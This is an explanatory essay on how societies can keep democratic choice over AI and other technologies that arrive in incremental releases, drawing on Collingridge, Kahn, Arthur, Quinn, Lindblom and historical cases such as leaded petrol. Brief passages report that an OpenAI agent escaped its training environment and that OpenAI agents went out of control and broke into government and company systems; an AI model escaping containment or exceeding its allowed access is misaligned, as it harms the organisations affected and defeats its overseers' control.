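# Democratic choice over AI and other technologies that arrive through incremental releases

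## What does it mean for a society to choose a technology that arrives in steps?

Democratic choice over a technology means that the people it will affect can decide whether it comes into use, in what form and how fast. The idea is easiest to apply to a single large object. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. A narrow majority voted no, and the plant never ran. That vote was a decision point, a moment when an identified body can say yes, no or not yet, and its answer is binding.

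Artificial intelligence arrives through incremental release, a series of versions that each differ a little from the last, so voters have no single object to accept or reject. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists five product launches between 22 September and 4 November 2026. They include two GPT-6 models, a version a week later that came close to the company's best at a fifth of the price, and a faster image generator. None of these was a sensible occasion for asking a country whether it wants transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. Yet transformative AI may well arrive in a release like these. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system generally smarter than humans, as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

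### Four strengths of democratic choice

Companies, governments and campaigners use the word "democratic" for arrangements that give people very different amounts of power. It helps to distinguish four of these arrangements.

| Strength | What people can do | What the decision-maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn of a decision early enough, and in enough detail, to form a view | Disclose the plan |
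| Being consulted | Give a view before the decision | Hear it, while staying free to ignore it |
| Being able to contest | Take the decision to a court, regulator or elected body that can delay it or send it back | Defend the decision, and change it after losing |
| Being able to bind | Say yes, no or not yet, directly or through a body that answers to them | Comply |

Only the power to bind creates a decision point. The strengths also do not always occur together. For example, voters in a referendum can bind a government while knowing very little about the question, and a well-informed public may have no power at all.

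### The decisions in one model's life

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) mapped the points in building an AI system at which the people it affects could have a say. The first is whether to build the system for a given use at all, and later ones cover data, labels, architecture and training objectives. They observe that a small number of people currently make most of the consequential choices. The sequence is longer for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, because it starts with a company's research plans and ends with the habits of people outside the company.

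The first step is choosing a research direction, and the company makes that choice. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. OpenAI told the public about this goal, which is more than many companies do, but only after choosing it.

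The next step is the data centre. The company and its investors choose the site, and a local authority usually has to grant a permit. Residents can object and sometimes win, so the public's formal powers are unusually strong at this stage. But those powers cover only land, water, noise and electricity. A town's refusal doesn't change the model and may only move the building elsewhere.

The training run, in which the model acquires its abilities, is again the developer's decision. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). So a halt at this stage is practical, but OpenAI imposed this one on itself, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

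Then the company's staff start using the model, before outsiders have seen it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned, and the public again had no role except to read about it.

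Release gets the most attention of any stage, and the developer decides here too. OpenAI and other AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement to assess risks and work with outside evaluators. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was bringing in researchers from two such evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. Evaluators can tell the public a good deal, but a voluntary agreement gives them no power to forbid a release. An approval law like those for new medicines would give that power to a public body.

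The developer then releases updates, which can reach everyone at once. In October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users around the world. A user who dislikes a new version can complain or leave.

Each firm, hospital and ministry makes its own decision about adoption, and the question that Bachmann and colleagues put first, whether this setting should have an AI system at all, becomes a practical one. Public agencies answer to elected officials and courts, and some workforces can bargain over new tools, so people can sometimes contest particular uses, but only one at a time.

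The last stage is dependence, which nobody decides on. Staff, budgets and other software adjust to the tool until going without it costs more than most organisations would pay. This is known as lock-in.

The public has the most formal power over buildings and particular uses of AI. Developers make almost all the decisions about how capable the models become and when to release them to the public.

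### The Collingridge dilemma

Public control of a technology tends to fail when people wait to see what it does before stepping in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

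Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later anyone could see the damage, but by then so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

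Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict a new technology's effects better. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and he held that people who choose a new technology decide under ignorance, meaning they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He acknowledged that all of this costs money.

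Croy objects that the remedy requires the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. To decide how correctable to make a technology, a developer has to estimate how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have judged what monitoring exhaust fumes would be worth. Croy more modestly advises keeping some correctable options among those under development, and relying on them more where experience shows that failure would be dangerous. The objection is a good one against seeking flexibility everywhere, but it has less force for frontier AI, because the developers have themselves given some indication of the severity. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would operate as if the risks were existential.

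Most later writers took up Collingridge's dilemma but not his remedy. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, examined how the literature on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy, uses his work, and found that it often cites him but engages little with his ideas. One neglected part is his account of why technologies become hard to change. Competition is one cause, since rivals put their effort into perfecting a single design and stop exploring others. Collingridge also thought that experts who work for large organisations and governments tend to be too optimistic about what their clients favour. Finally, he looked at physical scale in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, where long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

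Scale complicates the picture of AI as a series of small steps, because a model version is quick to replace but the data centres behind it have most of the features on Collingridge's list. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast high demand to be safe, build the supply, and then see consumption grow to use it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". AI demand may not grow in the same way, but a company in that position has a strong reason to try to make it grow.

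*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but often manageable. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the hazard was familiar, as with air pollutants from combustion, and in civil aviation, where engineers could build in several layers of precaution. The hard cases include risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to a technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions, so regulators' success elsewhere offers only limited reassurance about AI.

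People often confuse the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, which is the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. The book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) attributes this gap to science and technology speeding up while legal and ethical oversight slowed down. A parliament that could legislate in a week would solve the pacing problem but still face the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to legislate. The second half can also arise when technology spreads slowly. Cars took decades to become entrenched, so legislatures had plenty of time to act.

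### The case for releasing AI in steps

AI developers have their own answer to the problem of early ignorance. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment, which means putting successive versions into use and learning from each. Altman traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model whose full version the company at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. He now thinks that worry was misplaced. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the philosophy that OpenAI says it learned afterwards.

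In 2023, OpenAI argued for releasing weaker AI systems first. It said that most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong, so planning without experience of real use would be of limited value. Gradual releases would reduce the number of situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. They would also give people and institutions time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, and let them work out collectively what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

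Much of this resembles Collingridge's advice to accept ignorance, take limited steps and look out for errors. If a laboratory instead kept its systems secret until they were very powerful, the public would know less and probably decide less. But the argument works only if society can absorb the errors and institutions have time to react between releases. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought about AI, only one of which holds that society will get a chance to adapt, as it did with the printing press and the internet.

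Collingridge also argued, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote, that learning by trial and error needs co-ordination between "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". He never worked out how to identify the affected groups or give them real influence, which Genus and Stirling consider a serious gap. Still, he saw that small steps are safer when the people who bear the consequences of errors can refuse the next step. Iterative deployment lets those people send feedback but gives them no veto.

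In 2026, OpenAI's agents went out of control and broke into government systems and several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a conference in November, Altman described these incidents as lessons and defended iterative deployment, saying that facing reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe (凤凰网, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, 2026, a Chinese report relaying his remarks from the New York Times). The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in this process. In October, Altman had said that the world must put up with some bad uses of AI, though not with catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026). For now, the developer decides where the line between the two falls.

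OpenAI has repeatedly said that it should not make decisions about AI alone. In 2023 it called for "public consultation for major decisions". A few months later, its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) held that people everywhere should "democratically" decide the limits and default behavior of AI systems, though the company admitted that it had not yet worked out a mechanism for this. In April 2026 Altman wrote that key decisions should come from democratic processes and not just from AI labs.

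These documents come closest to naming someone who could refuse a system when they propose an international agency. The 2023 version would inspect the most powerful systems and could restrict their deployment, and the body that Altman and Pachocki describe would help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Both would deal mainly with catastrophic or existential risk, so a public that wanted to refuse a system because of its effects on work or schooling would need another way to do so. OpenAI also argued in 2023 that trying to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even AGI, would be risky and might not succeed. The public may therefore have a say in how the technology arrives, and perhaps in how fast, but the company treats the question of whether it arrives as largely closed.

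OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, comes closer to proposing decision points. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far such systems should exceed human intelligence. As Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should lie. They also do not say who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to one that did not.

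## How can steps that each seem acceptable add up to a result nobody chose?

People can agree to every step in a series and still end up with an outcome that all of them would have refused at the start. This can happen to customers, voters, buyers of a new technology, and even one person acting alone, though the causes and remedies differ.

### Customers who each make a small choice

In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they ran in all weathers. In good weather, many travellers drove, flew or took the bus instead. The railway earned too little to continue and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed those same travellers, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

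Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article. Travellers decided about one trip at a time, and no single trip could affect whether the railway survived, so each traveller sensibly took whatever suited them that day. The railway had to decide whether to keep or end the service based on all those trips combined. Kahn argued more generally that a hundred customers can each choose an option and together bring about a result a hundred times as large that they would not have voted for. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which customers choose.

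Kahn also suggested a way to tell whether the market had failed, which was to imagine asking all the residents how much they would pledge each year, through prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If they would have pledged more than they spent on fares, the railway's revenue understated what the trains were worth to them, because no ticket charged for the value of having a train available on days when they did not take it. The pledges might still have fallen short of the railway's costs, in which case closing the line would have been reasonable, but nobody asked the residents what they would pledge.

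The problem gets worse when small choices change later options. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* describes how passenger railways that were losing money found it harder to attract capital and good managers, and their service deteriorated. Later travellers were then choosing between good roads and bad trains. They may have preferred to drive, but earlier travellers' choices had helped make driving the better option.

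In 1982 the ecologist William Odum extended Kahn's idea to the environment. Almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Landowners converted it in hundreds of small tracts, and no public body decided whether the marshes as a whole should go. AI can spread in the same way. When people ask a chatbot instead of ringing their bank's helpline, the bank gets fewer calls and may close the helpline, though none of those people decided that it should close.

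### Voters who decide one release at a time

Giving people a vote on each step does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a country held a ballot on every major AI release, and its voters fell into three equal groups: artists, clerks and drivers. Each release makes two groups better off by 2 units and the third worse off by 5, and a different group loses each time. If people vote according to their own gains and losses, each release passes by two to one, but after three releases every group is worse off by 1 unit.

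| | Artists | Clerks | Drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1, an image generator | −5 | +2 | +2 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Release 2, an office assistant | +2 | −5 | +2 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Release 3, a driving system | +2 | +2 | −5 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | All would reject |

Suppose three groups vote on three releases, each of which gives two groups a gain of 2 and the third a loss of 5, with a different group losing each time. Every release wins comfortably, but each group ends up at 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so all three would have rejected the releases as a package.

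A majority vote counts how many people gain but not how much the others lose. Here each release creates total gains of 4 and a loss of 5, so the winners could not fully compensate the losers. A rule that required full compensation would have blocked all three releases. The result also depends on the groups taking turns losing. If the artists lost every time, the clerks and drivers would each finish at +6 and would approve the package, which might be unjust to the artists but would be a result the majority wanted.

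Foreseeing the result would not help these voters avoid it. The drivers can see that they will lose the third ballot however they vote on the first two, because the artists and clerks gain from the driving system regardless of the earlier results. The drivers may as well accept the gains from the first two ballots. The other groups are in the same position. All three could promise to reject everything, but on each ballot two groups would do better by breaking the promise. To avoid the result, they need a binding agreement or a single vote on the whole package.

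Comparing each new total with the starting point would also help. After two releases, the artists and clerks are both at −3, so they would outvote the drivers 2 to 1 in a ballot on whether to have both releases or neither. This comparison reveals the problem at the second release, while comparing each release with the one before never reveals it.

*Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that a single majority is guaranteed only when there is one issue with exactly two options. With several issues there can be several majorities, though people often speak of "the majority" as one group with one will. In the example, every voter is on the winning side twice and still ends up worse off.

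### Adopters who follow one another

A society can also lose a choice without any vote, because people have good reasons to copy what others have done. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when each person who adopts it makes it more valuable to the next. This can happen because makers learn from use and improve the product, or because adopters benefit from compatibility. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it. By contrast, hydroelectric power tends to become less attractive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first and each further dam costs more. Other sources of electricity therefore keep a share of the market.

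The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled competition between two technologies with increasing returns in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, each needing to replace a worn-out machine with technology A or technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each person knows what both are currently worth, picks the better one and keeps it.

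Suppose some people value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the others value B at 10 and A at 8. Each person who adopts a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who chooses later. The table shows the simplest case for someone who naturally prefers B, in which nobody has adopted B yet.

| A's lead in adopters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
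| 1 | 9 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | A |

Once A is three adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. People who prefer A choose it too, so the lead keeps growing and B never gets another customer. Only the gap matters, so this happens even if B already has some adopters. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that a lead is decisive when it is larger than the strength of a person's natural preference (here 10 − 8 = 2) divided by the amount each adopter adds (here 1).

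Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead moves up and down at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Arthur showed that one technology must eventually take the whole market, but that even an observer who knows everyone's tastes cannot predict which. In this example, if people settle ties by their own taste, the market locks in after nine adopters on average. The first adopter raises the chosen technology's chance of winning from one half to two thirds.

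The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose now that everyone values A at 10 and B at 8 at first, but that each adopter adds 1 to A and 2 to B. The first person chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and everyone after does the same for the same reason. After a hundred adopters, A is worth 110 to the next person. If those hundred people had chosen B, it would be worth 208. But nobody did, so B is still worth 8, and the next person would be foolish to choose it.

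Arthur found that small taxes or subsidies do little once the market has locked in to one technology. In the example with two tastes, getting a person who prefers B to choose it takes a subsidy larger than A's lead minus two, which is a little over 1 when the lead is three and over 98 when it is a hundred. He concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset. The Collingridge dilemma makes this difficult, because the outset is when a government knows least about which technology deserves its support.

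The model assumes, for simplicity, that adopters cannot wait and do not try to guess what later adopters will do. Arthur thought guessing would probably make matters worse, because a technology that people expect to win can win for that reason alone. But both technologies can survive if wider adoption eventually stops adding benefits. He also assumed that nobody owned either technology, which is untrue of most AI. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched its Java programming language based on Arthur's ideas. A company that understands increasing returns will work hard for an early lead, while its first customers may not realize how much their choices affect which technology wins.

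Some economists doubt that lock-in does much harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that past choices always shape present ones, usually harmlessly. People may also regret a choice because of something nobody could have known when they made it. They argue that neither case shows a market failure, which requires that people missed a better alternative that was known and feasible. They think such failures are hard to establish, partly because people who are losing out have a reason to organise a way to switch. They also dispute the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard.

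This is a strong reply to the claim that lock-in usually produces inferior products, but it is less convincing as a reply to concerns about democracy, because a society can lose its chance to decide even when the winning product is efficient. And when nobody could have foreseen the harm, it is even more important that people can change course later.

Lock-in also has political causes that Arthur's model omits. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a dissertation on human control of AI, argues that societies build policies and institutions around a widely used technology, and that people then accept it as a fact and stop debating it. He suggests, among other measures, limiting how many people may use a system. In Arthur's terms, that would keep the system's lead small enough for the alternatives to survive.

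### One person who keeps going

Shoppers, voters and adopters get into trouble partly because there are many of them, but the philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case with only one person. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting, and he gets $10,000 for each move up. He may never turn the dial back. Adjacent settings are so close that he cannot feel the difference between them.

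Each week he therefore seems to have a good reason to move up. If he always does, after a little over nineteen years he will have $10 million and be in terrible pain, and he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

He knows exactly where he is heading, because at the start of every week he may try out any settings he likes and compare them. His trouble is that his preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. The artists, clerks and drivers have the same problem as a group, because a majority prefers each new release to stopping, yet everyone prefers the start to the finish.

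The Canadian philosopher Chrisoula Andreou used Quinn's puzzle to argue that a community could ruin its environment even without the conflicts of interest usually blamed for environmental damage, such as the one between drivers who enjoy their cars and other people who breathe the fumes. She reasoned that each bit of pollution brings a real benefit and does negligible harm. University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives an example from the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. Each drive gives him some pleasure and, in normal circumstances, causes no meaningful harm through the atmosphere.

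If Andreou is right, ending the race between AI companies would not be enough to keep AI within the limits people want. A developer with no rivals, serving a public that agreed about everything, could still exceed those limits one release at a time.

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The self-torturer can use the free trials to find a range of settings where the money is good and the pain is bearable, then pick one, say 200. The choice will be somewhat arbitrary, since 201 would feel the same and pay more, so he has to treat the matter as settled when he gets to 200. If he reopens the question, moving to 201 will look as good as ever, and a week later moving to 202 will too.

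This advice is hard to justify because, on the standard view of rational choice, people should not turn down an option they prefer, all things considered, and at 200 the man prefers 201. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers several approaches, including an account of when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that moving up would always satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that he sometimes ought to stay put.

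Public limits have the same problem. According to the University of Reading article, the reasons for setting a limit near a given number are often too vague to rule out a small increase. A legislature that caps the capability of AI systems should therefore expect a reasonable-sounding request to raise the cap slightly as soon as developers reach it. The cap will probably rise unless it is hard to reopen.

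### The case for muddling through

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, thought that small steps were usually the best way to make policy. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official setting policy on inflation. In theory, the official should list and rank everything that matters, such as full employment and the protection of small savings. The official should then list every possible policy, from strict central control of prices to a completely free market, and calculate which does best. Lindblom thought this would take an enormous amount of inquiry and calculation. Real officials compare a few options that differ only slightly from current policy. They work out what they value as they go, for instance by deciding how much extra unemployment they would accept for slightly lower inflation.

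Lindblom saw this as a sound method and not merely a compromise. Officials who make a small change have little to predict, and they can check their prediction against what happens and correct mistakes fairly quickly. He also answered the worry that officials who consider so few options will overlook someone. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts his argument that every important interest has a watchdog, and that bargaining among these watchdogs can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any planner could.

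Altman's argument is probably the best defence of releasing AI in steps. It also counts against setting a limit too early. A law setting the limit at GPT-2 would have ruled out every later model because of a fear he now considers misplaced.

However, a group with a watchdog can still lose, as the artists, clerks and drivers all did despite having a voice and a vote. Lindblom was also writing about policies that governments keep revising. An official who raises a tax this year can lower it next year, but Ithaca's travellers could not get their railway back by buying more tickets.

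Kahn later found another weakness in gradual change while chairing the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which was opening the airline industry to competition in the late 1970s. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World* (1979), he says that he first wanted to move cautiously and examine the results at every step. Within fifteen months, he wanted to get as close to full deregulation as the law allowed, as fast as possible.

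His reason was that a half-deregulated market had distortions of its own. Continental Airlines, for example, had no right to fly east of Chicago, and it argued that it would be at a serious disadvantage if airlines that brought passengers into Chicago from the east could also compete on its western routes. An airline might do badly because of the remaining restrictions, even if it could have done well under free competition. So a society that judges a change step by step may also give up too soon, because the halfway point can be worse than either end.

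### When small steps are safe

Lindblom's method works when people can correct a bad step before it does much damage. Small steps are therefore safe if people can undo them, if they can see the effects of each step before taking the next, and if those effects do not compound.

The self-torturer would be in little danger if he could turn the dial back, because he could move up until the pain was no longer worth the money and then return to a comfortable setting. For voters, being able to undo one release at a time may not be enough. Suppose the three groups regret their choices and vote on withdrawing the image generator. The artists would gain 5, but the clerks and drivers would each lose 2, so the proposal would fail by 2 to 1. Proposals to withdraw the office assistant or the driving system would fail the same way. All three groups would vote to withdraw everything at once, but only if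 someone put that option on the ballot.

The next release often comes out before the effects of the last one appear. If a company releases a new version every month, and a harm takes eighteen months to measure, another eighteen versions will be out before anyone can judge the first. OpenAI's five launches in the autumn of 2026 came about eleven days apart on average. That may be long enough to find out whether users like a product, but not whether a year of doing homework with it harms their education. Waiting longer between steps does not always help. The self-torturer could wait a year at each setting and still feel no difference from the one before, so he has to compare settings that are further apart.

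Effects compound when one step makes the next more harmful or harder to undo. In Arthur's model, each person who chooses A raises the cost of bringing later people back to B. Suppose each new release makes an AI system 10% more expensive for a hospital to give up. After eighteen releases, giving it up would cost about 5.6 times as much as at the start. If the effects did not compound, the hospital could deal with each mistake separately, at roughly the same cost each time.

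A society can sometimes make up for failing one condition by doing better on another. Late discovery matters less when a change is easy to undo, but people need to learn about the effects of a permanent change beforehand, perhaps through a small trial. Delay and compounding are especially dangerous together, because correction gets harder while nobody can yet see the need for it.

Lindblom's approach suits steps that meet all three conditions. When a step clearly fails one, a society has reason to make the larger decision first, or at least to set a limit in advance. AI releases include both kinds of step. A company can withdraw an unpopular change to a chatbot's tone within days, but if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Someone would have to identify the releases that call for a decision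 before they go out, though the public would not need to vote on every release.

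## Where has gradual adoption closed off choices before?

Light-water nuclear reactors, leaded petrol, children's use of social media and chemicals that damage the ozone layer all became hard to give up before most people had any say over them. The table gives the same five facts about each. A "public decision" here is any choice by a public body to permit, halt or limit the technology, even one that few voters heard about.

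| | Light-water reactors | Leaded petrol | Social media for children | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1966, from US reactor safety advisers | 1922, from a chemist writing to US health officials | 2011, from US paediatricians | 1974, from two chemists in California |
| Early public decision | 1953, when the US government chose a naval design for a power station | 1924, when New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned it | 2023, when Utah passed a law limiting minors' use | 1975, when Oregon banned the chemicals in spray cans |
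| Spread by then | A prototype submarine engine | Less than two years of sales | Most American teenagers used it | About 800,000 tonnes a year |
| What reversal took | Nobody has reversed it | New car technology and national bans, ending in 2021 | Still under way | A treaty that governments kept tightening |
| Who paid | Taxpayers, reactor makers, electricity customers | Factory workers, then children | Children and parents, and now the platforms | Industry and its customers, taxpayers in rich countries, people exposed to more ultraviolet light |

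### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the uranium fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the early 1950s it was one of several promising designs. Others used graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and gas or liquid sodium to carry the heat. The US Navy wanted an engine small enough for a submarine, and a reactor cooled by pressurised water is compact. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which few countries could make, but the United States already had enrichment plants from its bomb programme.

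In 1953 the US government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, so it gave the job to the Navy's reactor team, which adapted a light-water reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The government also paid for experiments with other designs, but their development was already behind. From 1963 the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water stations at fixed prices to build a market, and lost heavily on them. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967 alone, and each one gave the builders more practice with the same design.

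Gas-cooled reactors at first looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The article cites a 1990 study of reactor lock-in by the economist Robin Cowan, and attributes the choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology. Light water was a sensible choice for submarines, and that choice did much to determine which reactors were later used to generate electricity.

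In 1966, while utilities were rushing to order nuclear reactors, the US government's expert advisers on reactor safety realised that if the core of a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building. Regulators responded by demanding better emergency cooling. By then, reconsidering the design itself would have meant asking utilities to abandon plants they had already ordered.

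France switched from its own gas-cooled reactor design to light-water reactors in 1969. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, which suggests that a determined government could still keep its options open, as Collingridge advised. Voters rarely got to choose between designs. Even in Austria's ballot on Zwentendorf, voters decided whether to run a finished light-water plant, not which kind to build.

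It is hard to say how much the world lost by settling on light-water reactors, because no rival design has had the same decades of money and practice that a fair comparison would need. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats civilian nuclear power as a safety success, with no projected radiation deaths from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and close to none from Fukushima in 2011. Both plants had light-water reactors, while the far deadlier Chernobyl accident involved a Soviet design that used graphite. A rival design might still have been cheaper or even safer than the light-water reactor.

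### Leaded petrol

By 1922 people could foresee the trouble with lead in petrol, though Collingridge was right that nobody could have in 1908. General Motors had recently discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and in October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that the compound could be a serious menace to public health. Sales began in early 1923.

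The first people to die from leaded gasoline were the workers who made its lead additive. Five died in 1924 after being poisoned at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and EHN, an environmental news service, reports that 11 more died and several dozen were disabled at General Motors and DuPont plants around the same time. A Standard Oil spokesman told reporters, "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest."

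The newspapers covered it anyway, and in the autumn of 1924 New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. It stayed on sale elsewhere until 5 May 1925, when the sellers stopped distributing it at the Surgeon General's suggestion (Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead, 1959). A conference met in Washington on 20 May. For a few months, before anyone depended on the fuel, the United States had something close to a decision point. But the Surgeon General had no power to ban the fuel, and the halt lasted only as long as the companies agreed to it.

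The conference was also preliminary. Its official record, the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), gives its purpose as finding out "whether or not there is a public health question." After the officials' opening speeches, Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, gave the first technical talk.

The conference left the verdict to a committee of seven experts. They were asked to report on the hazard "if possible by January 1 next", which gave them about seven months (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). The committee studied some 250 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's use. But it warned that years of wider use might produce a different result, and it asked for further research. The Public Health Service did not carry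 out the long-term study the committee wanted, and for decades most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry.

Lead accumulates in the body over years, so the committee knew that its seven-month inquiry into leaded petrol was likely to miss the main harm. The follow-up failed because nobody had a duty to carry it out and sales did not depend on it. Leaded petrol went back on the market in 1926, and within about ten years it made up about 90% of the petrol sold in the United States. In 1959 the industry wanted to add a third more lead to each gallon. The Surgeon General's new committee considered whether that small increase was acceptable and did not object.

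By then car makers had designed engines around the fuel. The reversal began largely because of new limits on smog, a different kind of pollution. To meet them, American manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from 1975. Lead ruins a converter, so those cars had to run on unleaded petrol, and filling stations had to sell it. Regulators separately ordered refiners to cut the lead in ordinary petrol, and in 1976 a federal court upheld the order after the industry sued.

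The benefits showed up quickly, with average lead levels in Americans' blood falling by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road use from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning. In the meantime, children suffered most of the harm, because lead damages the developing brain, and they had no way of knowing it was happening.

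### Social media for children

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. The age limit came from an American privacy law that Congress passed in 1998, before social media existed. The law restricts how companies collect data from children under 13. The limit was weak because many services just asked new users how old they were. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of cyberbullying, sexting and what it called "Facebook depression". Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to the average child.

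In March 2023 the US state of Utah passed a law limiting minors' use of social media. Australia went further and became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts, under a law passed in November 2024 that took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s off, but children and parents face no penalty. Social media was already an ordinary part of childhood when the ban began. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 52.4% of children aged 10 to 15 had an account on a restricted platform just before the ban. According to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. The number of children affected may be lower, because one child can hold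 several accounts.

Three months later, the share of children with an account had fallen to 42.1%. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to eSafety's summary of the results. A smaller study at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16.

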